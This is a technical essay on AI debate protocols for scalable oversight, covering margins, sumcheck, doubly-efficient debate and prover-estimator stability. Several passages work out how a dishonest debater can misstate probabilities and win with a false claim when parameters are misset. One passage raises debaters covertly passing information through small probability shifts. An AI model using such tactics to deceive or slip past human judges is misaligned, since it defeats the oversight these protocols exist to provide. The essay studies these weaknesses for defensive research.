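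Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem with Christiano, has called for debate experiments that use well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each question, and that test whether debate produces the correct answer with very high reliability. The more usual test is whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant amount. That takes many questions, so each one has to be quick and shallow. For example, an experiment needs about 1,560 questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55%. By contrast, 59 correct verdicts in a row would show with 95% confidence that a judge is right more than 95% of the time. In the experiment of Carro and colleagues, debate helped human judges considerably, but they were still wrong on more than two questions in five.

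A judge might meet Barnes's standard only on easy questions, so an experiment on close cases also has to control the margin. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a way to do this for ordinary AI judges, using answers at graded levels of quality, with pairs of identical answers as a control. A debate experiment could do the same by comparing debates in which 200 of the 300 drug studies are favourable with debates in which only 153 are.

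## Which proof systems can settle a threshold question without any margin?

A weak checker can sometimes settle a threshold question even when the value is exactly at the threshold. It can do this if every small question has a fixed answer and it has either a formula for those answers or a debater who can find the exact step that is wrong.

### Checking an exact count

Suppose a formula has three variables, x, y and z, each true or false, and the formula is true when at least two of them are true. There are eight ways to assign the values, and the question is whether the formula is true for at least four of them. It is true for exactly four, so the margin is zero. Anyone can check eight cases by hand, but a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10^90 cases, too many for any computer to check.

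The sumcheck protocol, devised by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, lets a weak verifier check the exact count with help from a powerful prover it doesn't trust. As *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) explains, it reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about a single value at a random point. The two parties first write true as 1 and false as 0, and turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Here the polynomial is

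g(x, y, z) = xy + yz + xz − 2xyz.

The count is the sum of g over all eight cases. The parties work modulo a prime larger than any possible count, say 101, so they keep only remainders after division by 101. In the first round, the prover sums g over the four combinations of y and z, leaving x as a variable. The verifier checks the result and replaces x with a random number. They repeat this for y and then z.

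| Round | Prover sends | Verifier adds the values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Value to defend next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4, the claimed count | x = 5 | 11 |
| 2 | y + 5 | 5 + 6 = 11 | y = 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 35 − 58z | 35 − 23 = 12 | z = 2 | −81 |

Finally, the verifier puts the three random numbers into the original formula and gets g(5, 7, 2) = 35 + 14 + 10 − 140 = −81. This matches, so it accepts the count of four.

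Suppose the prover claims five instead. Its first polynomial must then have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 5, so it can't send the correct one, 2x + 1. It might send 3x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the verifier's random number has at most a 1 in 101 chance of being the point where they agree. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false value in the next round, such as 16 instead of 11 when x = 5, and faces the same problem again. Over three rounds, the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 3/101. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a general limit on this probability, which is the number of variables times the polynomial's degree, divided by the prime. With 300 variables the prime must exceed 2^300, which makes the chance of error negligible.

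The same limit applies whether the prover overstates the count by one or by a trillion. Once the verifier has the exact count, it only has to compare that number with t. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) notes that the verifier can do all this in polynomial time. The prover may have to do far more work, since it must add up all the cases.

### One prover and a black box

Sumcheck fails for human judgement at its last step. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) points out that the verifier must be able to evaluate the polynomial at a random point. If the polynomial is given by a formula, the verifier can simply substitute the values. But if x, y and z are binary digits that label eight studies, and g is the judge's verdict on the study with that label, then there is no study (5, 7, 2) for the judge to read. The verifier could fit a polynomial to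 the judge's verdicts, but its value at (5, 7, 2) depends on all eight, so the verifier would have to ask for every one.

Sumcheck is central to the proof of IP = PSPACE, the theorem that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The theorem is false when the computation can consult certain black boxes, as Fortnow (1994) and Chang et al. (1994) explained. Guan, Kalai and colleagues note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) that it becomes true again if the black box also answers questions at points like (5, 7, 2), but a human judge can't answer such questions.

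Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if the result depends on every one of the judge's answers being right, and nobody points out a wrong one, the verifier has to check them all. They therefore assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers change. A prover with a false result must then misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers, so checking 2/ε of them at random exposes the lie at least 86% of the time.

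Robustness is a kind of margin. If 200 of 300 studies are favourable, 50 would have to change to remove the majority, so the verifier needs to check about 13 answers. If only 153 are favourable, three changes are enough, and the formula gives 300 checks, as many as there are studies. The verifier can do far less work when the computation is very robust. In an experiment by Guan and colleagues, it typically made about 76 queries, while evaluating the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million.

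An older method, the set lower bound protocol of Goldwasser and Sipser, also needs a gap. UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025) describes a prover who wants to convince a verifier that a set is large. The verifier can't list the set but can check whether any given item belongs to it. Suppose the verifier knows that the set has either at least 1,024 members or at most 512. The verifier picks a random hash function that assigns every possible item to one of 4,096 slots, then names a slot at random. The prover must then produce a member of the set that falls in that slot.

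If the set has 512 members, they occupy at most 512 slots, so the prover succeeds at most 12.5% of the time. If it has 1,024, some members share a slot, but the prover can succeed about 22% of the time. The verifier repeats this 300 times with fresh hash functions and accepts if the prover succeeds more than 51 times. The verifier will then be wrong less than 5% of the time in either case, but this guarantee doesn't cover a set of 700 members.

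Some problems have a gap of this size built in. In the standard example, given in lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, a prover wants to show that two networks of n points are different, and not the same network with its points relabelled. A set built from the two networks has 2 × n! members if they differ and n! if they don't, and never a number in between.

For a smaller gap, the verifier can ask for several members at once. If one set is 1% larger than another, the set of all lists of 70 members drawn from it is about twice as large, because 1.01^70 is about 2. The prover then has to produce 70 members whose combined label falls in the chosen slot. In general, a gap of a fraction ε requires lists of about 0.7/ε members. *Lecture 20* (2020), from the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, similarly shows that a method for counting to within a constant factor can be used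 to count to within a fraction ε, with an amount of computation polynomial in 1/ε.

Unlike sumcheck, the set lower bound protocol works with a black box, because the verifier only has to check whether items belong to the set. It could therefore be used with a consistent human judge, but it would be impractical for a close question. Distinguishing 151 favourable studies from 150 would require the prover to supply lists of 105 studies. With the settings above, the verifier needs at least 52 successes, each requiring 105 verdicts, so the judge would have to give more than 5,000 verdicts to settle a question about 300 studies.

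### An opponent who can find the error

With a second debater, one verdict from the judge is enough to settle a threshold question. Suppose that 150 of 300 studies are favourable and Alice claims that 151 are, which would make a majority. Suppose also that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same study, and that Bob, the second debater, can predict every verdict.

In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems for this situation. The first, Theorem 5.1, uses bisection, much like the debate about counting primes. Alice states the running tally after the first 150 studies. If she says 80, the correct tally, she implies that the second half has 71 favourable studies when it has only 70, so Bob chooses the second half. If she says 81, he chooses the first. After nine halvings, one study is left, and Alice's tally is right before it and wrong after it. The judge reads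 that study and Bob wins. If 151 studies really were favourable, Alice could give the correct tally every time, and the last step would be right whichever halves Bob chose.

The theorem covers any computation, not just a tally. If the computation takes T steps and uses memory S, the debaters need time of order T log T, slightly more than the computation itself takes. The judge's side needs time of order S log T, because Alice has to state the full contents of the memory at each halving. The number of questions a human must answer does not depend on the length of the computation.

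Theorem 5.3 removes the dependence on memory by adding cross-examination, which lets the judge read selected parts of the debate and question copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this takes at most one human judgement. In both theorems the honest debater wins every time. Whether Alice's claim is off by one study or by a hundred doesn't matter, because Bob doesn't have to search for the error by sampling.

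*Debate is efficient with your time*, a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. In its method, Alice again writes out the whole computation, this time as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Bob names a gate, and the judge reads its number, its claimed output and its two inputs, for a total of log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. The paper allows about five gates per input for a majority vote, so a vote over 300 studies needs about 1,500 gates and the judge reads about 14 bits. That is close to the minimum, because any function that depends on all 300 inputs requires at least nine bits.

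These results do not require a margin. They concern functions with an exact yes-or-no answer, and the 14 bits are enough whether 151 or 299 studies are favourable. But the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the small judgements are fixed bits that the judge can look up. The paper leaves open what happens when debaters have limited power or when judging the debate requires consulting human values.

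Limited power matters because the full computation may be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that an AI system may solve a problem quickly with shortcuts that people can't check, while a version using only steps they can check would be far longer. If a claim depends on the majority of 99 subclaims, each of which depends on 99 more, and so on for four levels, there are about 96 million small questions at the bottom. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Bob could still win with a single human judgement, but only if the debaters worked through all 96 million.

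The margin matters again when Bob can't do the full computation. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of small questions that Bob and the judge must ask between them, even if they can see how the whole claim breaks down into such questions. To be right 95% of the time, they must ask at least about 200 if the answers at every point split 66 to 33, and at least 5.6 million if they split 50 to 49. The calculation assumes a perfectly consistent judge, so the whole difference comes from Bob's inability to do the full computation.

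### When the answers are random

Complexity theorists have two main definitions of what it means for a program that flips coins to solve a yes-or-no problem in polynomial time. The class BPP requires a gap between the two cases. The program must output yes with probability at least 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and at most 1/3 when it is no. By the formula given earlier, a majority vote over about 50 runs is then right at least 95% of the time. The class PP requires no gap, so the program only has to output yes more than half the time when the right answer is yes, and at most half the time when it is no.

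Debaters with unlimited power can settle a threshold question without any margin when its randomness can be written out in full. For example, a PP program that flips 50 coins may output yes on just one more than half of the 2^50 possible sequences of flips. Its margin is then 2^−50, and finding the answer by majority vote would take about 2 × 10^30 runs. But the sequences are part of the computation, so Alice can state exactly how many of them lead to a yes, and Bob can bisect her count. Every problem in PP is in PSPACE for the same reason.

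Nobody can list the circumstances that would make a human rater call a study flawed on one day and sound on another, so the only way to check the probability that raters find a flaw is to ask them again. Suppose Alice says that raters find the flaw 51% of the time and Bob says 49%. Whichever of them is wrong can argue exactly as an honest debater would if their figure were true, so the judge may hear the same debate in both cases. Only new answers from raters can distinguish the two, and by the earlier calculation that takes about 6,800 answers for 95% confidence, however skilled the debaters are.

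Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a similar argument in the 2026 paper. They construct a single debate that fits two inputs with opposite right answers, and use it to show that choosing at random which bits to read barely reduces the number a judge must read. But the bits are fixed in that model, so a judge who reads the right one learns the truth immediately, whereas a rater's single answer reveals almost nothing about whether the probability is 49% or 51%. For random judges, the 2023 paper therefore adopts the gap from BPP, which requires the full computation to output yes with probability above 2/3 or below 1/3. Its theorem doesn't cover probabilities in between.

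## What margin does doubly-efficient debate assume?

Theorem 6.2, the 2023 result on random judges, has two conditions. The first, taken from BPP, requires the probability of acceptance to be above 2/3 for yes-cases and below 1/3 for no-cases. The second limits how strongly the verdict may react to small changes in the judge's probabilities. A long majority vote can meet the first condition even when the judge is almost evenly split, but meeting the second then takes a great deal of computation.

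### Efficient for the debaters and for the judge

In the 2018 version of debate, an honest debater might have to search through every possible solution to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either. The number of human judgements should ideally stay the same however long the computation is.

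Only the judge's questions go to real people. When a debater needs a person's answer, it predicts it from what it learned in training, and these predictions don't count towards the number of questions people answer. After training, people answer no questions, and the first debater's answer stands unless the second objects.

### The Lipschitz condition

A computation is K-Lipschitz if shifting every judgement's probability by at most e shifts the final probability by at most K times e. More exactly, let O be the real judge and O′ any other judge. For every input x,

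|P(yes on x with O) − P(yes on x with O′)| ≤ K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

Suppose a computation picks one study at random, asks the judge whether it is favourable, and returns the answer. If the judge's probability of saying yes rises by 0.001 for every study, the probability that the computation returns yes also rises by 0.001, so K is 1. Now suppose a computation asks 100 questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. The result is certain if the judge answers every question with certainty, but a 0.1% chance of error on each question gives a 9% chance of a wrong result. When the chance of error on each question is very small, the chance of a wrong result is about 100 times as large, so K is 100. In the worst case, a computation with T steps can have a K of about T.

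The condition is there because a debater could misstate every probability slightly. In a computation of T steps, misstatements of only about 1/T each can add up to a large change in the verdict. In the 2024 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also defend the condition as reasonable. Any estimate of how people would answer contains small errors, and they argue that a result those errors can overturn is hardly worth computing accurately. This argument is convincing for the odd-or-even question but less so for a close vote, where the result means something and a finer measurement would reveal it.

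The condition is also a problem for the paper's opening example, a legal contract in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and is acceptable only if a rater approves every one. If raters approve each passage 99.99% of the time, the contract passes 90% of the time. If they approve each one 99.89% of the time, it passes only 33% of the time. Lowering the approval probability for each passage by 0.001 therefore lowers the contract's probability of passing by 0.57, so K is at least 570. Using the majority vote of many raters on each passage would make K much smaller, unless raters are almost evenly split on some passage.

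### How the debate runs

Alice claims that the computation says yes with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes it. When the judge always gave the same answers, Alice could write out every step and Bob could name a wrong one. With a random judge, a step may have no single right answer for Bob to point to, so Alice states probabilities instead. The protocol first fixes a number d, equal to 150K rounded up, which sets how precise she must be. Each step of the computation is then one round:

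1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. For the caffeine review, she might say that a rater would find a flaw in a certain study with probability 0.75.
2. The debaters toss a coin with that probability together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.17. This is below 0.75, so the bit is 1 and the debate continues as if the rater had found a flaw.
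3. Bob may challenge the stated probability, which ends the debate. The judge then puts the question to raters r = 192d² ln 100 times. If the share of yeses differs from Alice's figure by 1/(4d) or more, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.
4. If Bob never challenges, the last bit is the verdict.

The coin is fair if at least one debater picks a number at random, because adding any fixed number to a random one and dropping the whole part gives a result that is just as random. Cross-examination keeps the numbers secret because separate copies of the debaters supply them.

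Even an honest Alice with a true claim can lose, because the debate follows one random run of the computation, which may output "no" up to a third of the time. The theorem therefore guarantees only that an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is true, and that a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest Bob. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority result of 150 debates is correct at least 95% of the time.

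### Why small misstatements stay small

An honest Alice estimates each probability from many predicted judgements, enough to be within 1/(8d) of the truth at every step with probability at least 98%. If Bob challenges, the judge's own estimate is also within 1/(8d) of the truth with probability at least 98%. When both are that accurate, the two estimates differ by less than 1/(4d), and Alice wins the challenge.

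Bob makes his own estimate at each step and challenges Alice's if the two differ by 1/(2d) or more, so her dishonesty can go unchallenged if her estimates stay close to his. The figures in this table are for K = 1, where d is 150.

| Alice's misstatement | What an honest Bob does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3/(8d), or 0.0025 | Almost never challenges | The debate continues with a slightly wrong probability |
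| Between 0.0025 and 0.005 | May or may not challenge | Bob wins at least 98% of challenges; otherwise the debate continues |
| 3/(4d), or 0.005, and above | Almost always challenges | Bob wins at least 98% of challenges |

If a debate reaches the end unchallenged, each of Alice's probabilities was almost certainly within 1/d of the truth. The proof then treats the debate as an ordinary run of the computation with a different judge, whose probabilities are the ones Alice stated. It constructs this judge backwards from the last step, replacing one probability at a time. Since the new judge's probabilities differ from the real judge's by at most 1/d, the Lipschitz condition limits the change in the final probability to K/d, which is at most 1/150. The number of steps, T, does not appear in this bound. Without the Lipschitz condition, misstatements of 1/d at each step could change the final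 probability by as much as T/d.

The remaining errors come from chance in the estimates. For a true claim, Alice wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², which is about 0.63. For a false one, she wins with probability at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50, which is 2/5. The errors on a false claim therefore add 1/15 to the original 1/3, where adding 1/6 would bring it to one half.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that if Bob is honest and Alice estimates the probabilities carefully but then shifts them all by less than 1/(16d), her chance of winning stays within about 1/100 of the computation's probability of outputting yes. They worry that she could use this freedom to pass on information unrelated to the question. They propose letting Bob also challenge the average misstatement over the last W steps, which exposes a constant shift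 of about 1/(d√W). With W = 100, this exposes a shift ten times smaller than 1/d, but the judge has to examine 100 steps instead of one.

### The price of one challenge

The judge's work grows as K² and doesn't depend on the length of the computation. With the constants printed in the paper, however, even K = 1 is expensive. It gives d = 150 and

r = 192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

judgements to settle one challenge. At five minutes each, that is about 1.7 million hours, or 830 people working full time for a year. The judge saves work over answering every question in the computation only if there are more than about 20 million of them.

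The count is this high partly because the proof uses a weaker inequality than Hoeffding's, which would give the same guarantee with a sixth as many judgements, about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The Lean version has different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those. It also replaces the debaters' joint coin toss with an outside source of randomness, according to Irving (2023) in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide to the code, explains that the formal proof covers correctness and that the only resource it counts is questions to the judge. Better constants would reduce the number of judgements each challenge needs, but that number would still grow as K².

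The debaters have to do more work than the judge. For K = 1 and a computation of 10,000 steps, the honest debater draws about 60 million predicted judgements at each step, or 600 billion in all. Alice's estimate of the share of raters who would say yes must also be within 1/(8d), or a tenth of a percentage point, of the true share on every question. More sampling won't help if her model of human judgement is biased by more than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be attributing too much power to the debaters, and they leave open whether an approximate model of human judgement would be enough.

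### A majority of 10,000 judgements

The paper gives no figures for a majority vote, but they can be worked out from its definition. Suppose a computation collects 10,000 independent judgements, each a yes with probability p, and returns the majority answer. The margin m is |p − 1/2|.

We can find K by imagining a less favourable judge. If p is 2/3, a yes majority remains practically certain after small changes. But once the new judge's probability falls a little below one half, the verdict changes from almost certain yes to almost certain no. A shift of slightly more than m has changed the final probability by nearly 1, so K is slightly less than 1/m.

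K is limited because the verdict is partly random when p is very close to one half. The number of yeses has a standard deviation of about 50. A shift of 0.001 in every probability moves the expected count by 10, which changes the chance of a majority by at most 8 percentage points. In general, K for a majority of T judgements is at most about 0.8√T, which is 80 here.

| Judge says yes | 1/m | K | K² as a share of T | Judgements to settle one challenge |
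|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% of the time | 6 | 5.6 | 0.3% | 610 million |
| 55% | 20 | 16 | 2.7% | 5.3 billion |
| 51% | 100 | 55 | 30% | 60 billion |
| 50% | no limit | 80 | 64% | 127 billion |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem saves the judge work only when K is much smaller than √T. The fourth column shows why, leaving the constants aside. When the margin is large, K² is a tiny fraction of T. As the margin shrinks, K approaches √T, and settling one challenge takes about as many judgements as the whole vote. With the constants included, debate never saves work on a vote of this size. (Nobody would need a debate for such a uniform vote anyway, since a small random sample is enough when p is 2/3.)

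The proof uses a weaker condition than the one in the definition. The definition covers every possible replacement judge, but the proof uses only judges within 1/d of the real one and requires only that the result change by less than 1/150. On that basis, d = 7 would be enough at p = 2/3, and a challenge would take about 43,000 judgements instead of 610 million. The same d would also work for a vote of a million judgements, where it would substantially reduce the number of judgements needed. At p = 0.55, a challenge would take about 640,000 judgements, and at p = 0.51 about 3 billion. At p = 0.5 there would be no improvement.

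With 10,000 judgements and p = 0.51, the majority vote accepts 98% of the time, well above the 2/3 that the gap condition requires. The condition applies to the final result, and a majority of many judgements can turn a small lean into a near-certain verdict. At this number of judgements, the condition holds as long as p is at least 0.0022 away from one half. A single random judgement has a K of only 1, but it meets the condition only if p is above 2/3 or below 1/3. Adding judgements makes the gap condition easier to meet but raises K.

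Every other procedure faces the same trade-off. Suppose a procedure returns yes with probability above 2/3 when every judgement has probability 1/2 + m, and below 1/3 when every judgement has probability 1/2 − m. These judgement probabilities differ by 2m on every question, and the probability of a yes changes by more than 1/3, so K must be greater than 1/(6m). For a margin of 0.01, that is about 16.7. A vote of 465 judgements only just meets the gap condition at this margin, and its K of 17 is close to that minimum. But its K² is again 64% of the number of judgements, so debate saves the judge no work. The judge's work grows as K², so it grows at least as fast as 1/m², as it does when the judge samples without debaters.

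### One close case raises the cost of all

K applies to the whole computation because it is defined as the largest effect over all inputs, and d is fixed before the debate begins. Suppose a company uses the same vote of 10,000 judgements on each of 1,000 questions. Raters say yes two-thirds of the time on 999 of them and 51% of the time on the last one. That question raises K from 5.6 to 55 for all 1,000, so each challenge takes about 97 times as many judgements.

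If the company sets d for the typical question and ignores the close one, Alice can win with a false claim. For example, in a vote of a billion judgements, a d of 900 is right when p is 2/3, but p might be 49.99% on one question. The expected number of yeses is then 100,000 short of half, which is more than six standard deviations, so the correct answer is clearly no and the gap condition holds. Alice states a probability of 50.01% at every step. If Bob challenges her, the judge collects 716 million judgements and finds a difference of about 0.0002. This is less than the permitted 1/(4d), or 0.00028, so Alice wins. If Bob doesn't challenge her, the debate simulates a vote at 50.01%, which almost always comes out as yes, so she wins in that case too. The guarantee fails because d was set for a K of 6, while the true K for this question is about 7,500.

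This is hard to prevent by sorting the questions first, since nobody knows the margins in advance. For some computations, K has a known ceiling, such as 0.8√T for a majority. Using the ceiling is safe, but it gives up the savings on easy questions.

### What a narrower gap would cost

The proof doesn't depend on the specific values 2/3 and 1/3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't calculate what happens with a narrower gap, but their proof contains everything needed to do so. Suppose the computation accepts yes-cases with probability above 1/2 + g and no-cases with probability below 1/2 − g. The theorem as stated has g = 1/6.

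One way to handle a smaller g is to shrink every error in the proof in proportion to it. The Lipschitz error K/d was 1/150, which is g/25, so d becomes 25K/g. The other errors come from estimates that failed 1/50 of the time, which is 3g/25. Keeping those proportions gives

r = 120,000 × (K²/g²) × ln(50/(3g)).

With g = 1/6 and K = 1, this is again 19.9 million. With g = 0.05, so that yes-cases have a probability above 55% and no-cases below 45%, it is 279 million. The honest debater's advantage also shrinks, because their probability of winning is at least 1/2 + 0.6g, which is 53% when g = 0.05. It then takes about 1,660 debates instead of 150 for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If every debate ends in a challenge, the judge's total work grows slightly faster than 1/g⁴ as g shrinks.

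Widening the gap before the debate starts takes much less work. The debaters can argue about a longer computation that runs the original n times and takes the majority. With g = 0.05, 19 runs are enough to bring the probabilities back above 2/3 and below 1/3. Taking the majority of 19 runs multiplies K by at most 3.5, so the judge's work on each challenge grows about twelvefold.

| g | Runs needed | K multiplied by | Judgements per challenge if K was 1 |
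|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 20 million |
| 0.05 | 19 | 3.5 | 250 million |
| 0.01 | about 465 | 17 | 5.9 billion |

The number of debates stays at 150, so the judge's total work grows only as 1/g². The debaters' work still grows as about 1/g⁴, because the computation is longer and each step needs more precision. Either method can handle any gap above zero if we know a lower bound on g, but the work required grows without limit as g approaches zero.

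The gap is a stronger assumption when the debaters have to find a solution as well as check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the theorem to this case in Theorem 7.2. For example, Alice might propose a research plan and defend it against Bob. If a good plan exists, the judge's full checking process must accept at least one plan with probability above 2/3. If none exists, the process must accept every possible plan with probability below 1/3, so a single borderline plan among all those Alice could propose breaks the condition.

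## What does prover-estimator debate mean by stability, and how does it depend on the margin?

Doubly-efficient debate assumes the debaters can work through the whole computation. Prover-estimator debate drops that assumption but requires stability, which means small errors about the parts of an argument can't add up to a large error about its conclusion. A number ρ measures how much errors can grow between the parts and the conclusion. For the claim that a share v is above a threshold t, ρ is about v/(v − t), so it grows without limit as the margin v − t approaches zero. The protocol has to account for ρ again at every level of the debate, so a small margin is a much bigger problem in a deep debate than in a shallow one.

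### One debater splits, the other estimates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in 2025 and revised it in July 2026, when they corrected an error in the main theorem. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. The protocol draws a yes or a no with Bob's probability, and Alice receives a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
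2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol draws a set of answers from these probabilities and works out whether they would make the claim true. If Alice said "too low", she gains the result (1 or 0) minus Bob's earlier probability, which can be negative. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed. If she said "about right", nobody gains or loses.
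5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the new claim, with the probability Bob gave it, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After d splits, the judge answers the last small question, and this answer takes the place of the random draw.

Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level. With one split and a ρ of 3, the opening draw is worth 1/9, the check on the split is worth 1/3, and the judge's answer is worth 1.

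In earlier recursive debates, the opponent chose which subclaim to attack, so an honest opponent had to know where the flaw was. In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Suppose Alice's claim is true only if all nine of its parts are true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can consistently give the whole claim a probability of 0 and each part a probability of 8/9 by adding that exactly one part is false. Whichever part Alice picks has a one in nine chance of being false, as Bob estimated, so she can't predict whether his estimate is too high or too low, and she earns nothing on average.

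Now suppose that all nine parts are true. Bob can give the same estimates. They still agree with each other, so the check in step 4 finds nothing wrong. He is completely wrong about the whole claim, but his estimate for each part is off by only 1/9, and that is the only error revealed when the judge confirms the part that Alice picked. The protocol has to penalize that slight error heavily enough to deter him, and ρ specifies how heavily.

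### How ρ follows from the margin

A claim is ρ-stable if, for every e, its answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × e whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, however the errors are correlated. The nine-part claim has a ρ of 9, because Bob can make the whole claim's answer wrong every time while making each part's answer wrong only one time in nine.

For threshold questions, ρ has a simple formula. Suppose k of q pieces of evidence are favourable and the claim needs τ of them. Overturning it takes at least k − τ + 1 errors on favourable pieces. If each piece is wrong with probability at most e, the expected number of such errors is at most ke. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the number reaches k − τ + 1 is at most ke divided by k − τ + 1. Bob can reach this limit by making his errors always come in groups of exactly that size. Therefore

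ρ = k / (k − τ + 1).

When there are many pieces, dividing the top and bottom by q gives about v/(v − t). Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a ρ of 4 for a majority claim backed by two-thirds of the studies, and the formula gives the same value, since 2/3 divided by 1/6 is 4. With 200 favourable studies out of 300 and 151 needed, ρ is 200/50, which is also 4. If only 153 studies are favourable, ρ rises to 153/3, or 51.

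| Favourable | Needed | Errors that overturn the claim | ρ | Chance of overturning it, independent errors | Chance of overturning it, worst correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.000001% | 1.8% |
| 6 of 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.15% | 3% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8.6% | 9% |

The last two columns assume that each study has a 1% chance of being wrong. If errors are independent, a sixth favourable study, which gives the majority one spare vote, cuts the risk from 4.9% to 0.15%. If Bob can correlate the errors, it only cuts the risk from 5% to 3%. Even unanimous evidence can't bring ρ below 1, because all nine studies might be wrong together. When a majority of many studies decides the question, ρ can't fall below about 2.

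The formula is different when the right answer is no. Overturning a no takes τ − k errors on the q − k unfavourable pieces, so ρ is (q − k)/(τ − k), or about (1 − v)/(t − v). The two cases are symmetric for a majority threshold, but not for others. Suppose a product must pass more than 90% of its safety checks. If it passes 95%, the claim that it meets the standard has a ρ of about 0.95/0.05, or 19. If it passes 85%, the claim that it fails has a ρ of only about 0.15/0.05, or 3, although the margin is the same. Overturning the first claim takes wrong verdicts on about one in 19 of the passed checks, while overturning the second takes wrong verdicts on about a third of the failed checks.

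Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in scientific reviews, where reviewers drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds. A majority of 5 of 9 studies would fail that test, because dropping one favourable study leaves a tie. Majorities of 6 of 9 and 9 of 9 would both pass, although their values of ρ differ.

### The same number in complexity theory

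This ρ is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a refinement of ordinary block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of answers whose joint reversal changes the verdict. Ordinary block sensitivity counts only blocks that don't overlap, while the fractional version allows overlap and gives each block a weight. The weights of all the blocks containing any given answer can add up to at most 1, and fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under that limit.

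With 9 of 9 studies favourable, each study belongs to 70 of the 126 minimal blocks, so each block can have a weight of 1/70, for a total of 126/70, or 1.8. With 6 of 9 favourable, the minimal blocks are 15 pairs and each favourable study belongs to five of them, so each pair can have a weight of 1/5, for a total of 3. If Bob picks blocks at random in proportion to these weights and reverses the chosen block, he changes the verdict as often as possible for a given error rate on each study.

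*Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) attributes this measure to a 2013 paper by Tal, which also introduced fractional certificates and showed that the two always have the same value. The 2026 paper explains that they are two sides of one linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. For certificates, the weights go on the studies instead of the blocks. Every sensitive block must contain studies with a total weight of at least 1, and the aim is to minimise the overall weight. With 6 of 9 favourable, a weight of 1/2 on each of the six favourable studies is enough, and the total is again 3.

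In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the opponent, Bob, picks a study at random with probability proportional to these weights. If Alice's claim is false, the studies she lied about form a sensitive block, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them. When Alice claims that 200 of 300 studies are favourable but fewer than 151 actually are, he finds a lie at least a quarter of the time. When she claims 153, his chance may be only 1 in 51. His chance of following a lie through all d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. ρ is therefore roughly the number of parts that someone has to check at each level to find a false one. Li and colleagues also show that the ε-robustness assumed in single-prover protocols implies a ρ of at most about 1/ε.

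Rearranging the steps of a long argument can't avoid a large ρ. If a tree of subclaims computes the same majority of the 300 studies, the product of the largest ρ at each level is at least the ρ of the whole vote. This follows from multiplying the study weights along each path of the tree. When 153 studies are favourable, the product is at least 51.

### What Theorem 6.1 promises

Theorem 6.1, the main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, has a completeness part and a soundness part. The completeness part assumes that Alice has a way to split the claim that is ρ-stable at every step, and that she knows the right answer to every subclaim that arises, which the paper calls provability. She can then expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. The conditions may fail on a small fraction of questions, and the guarantee then covers only the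 rest.

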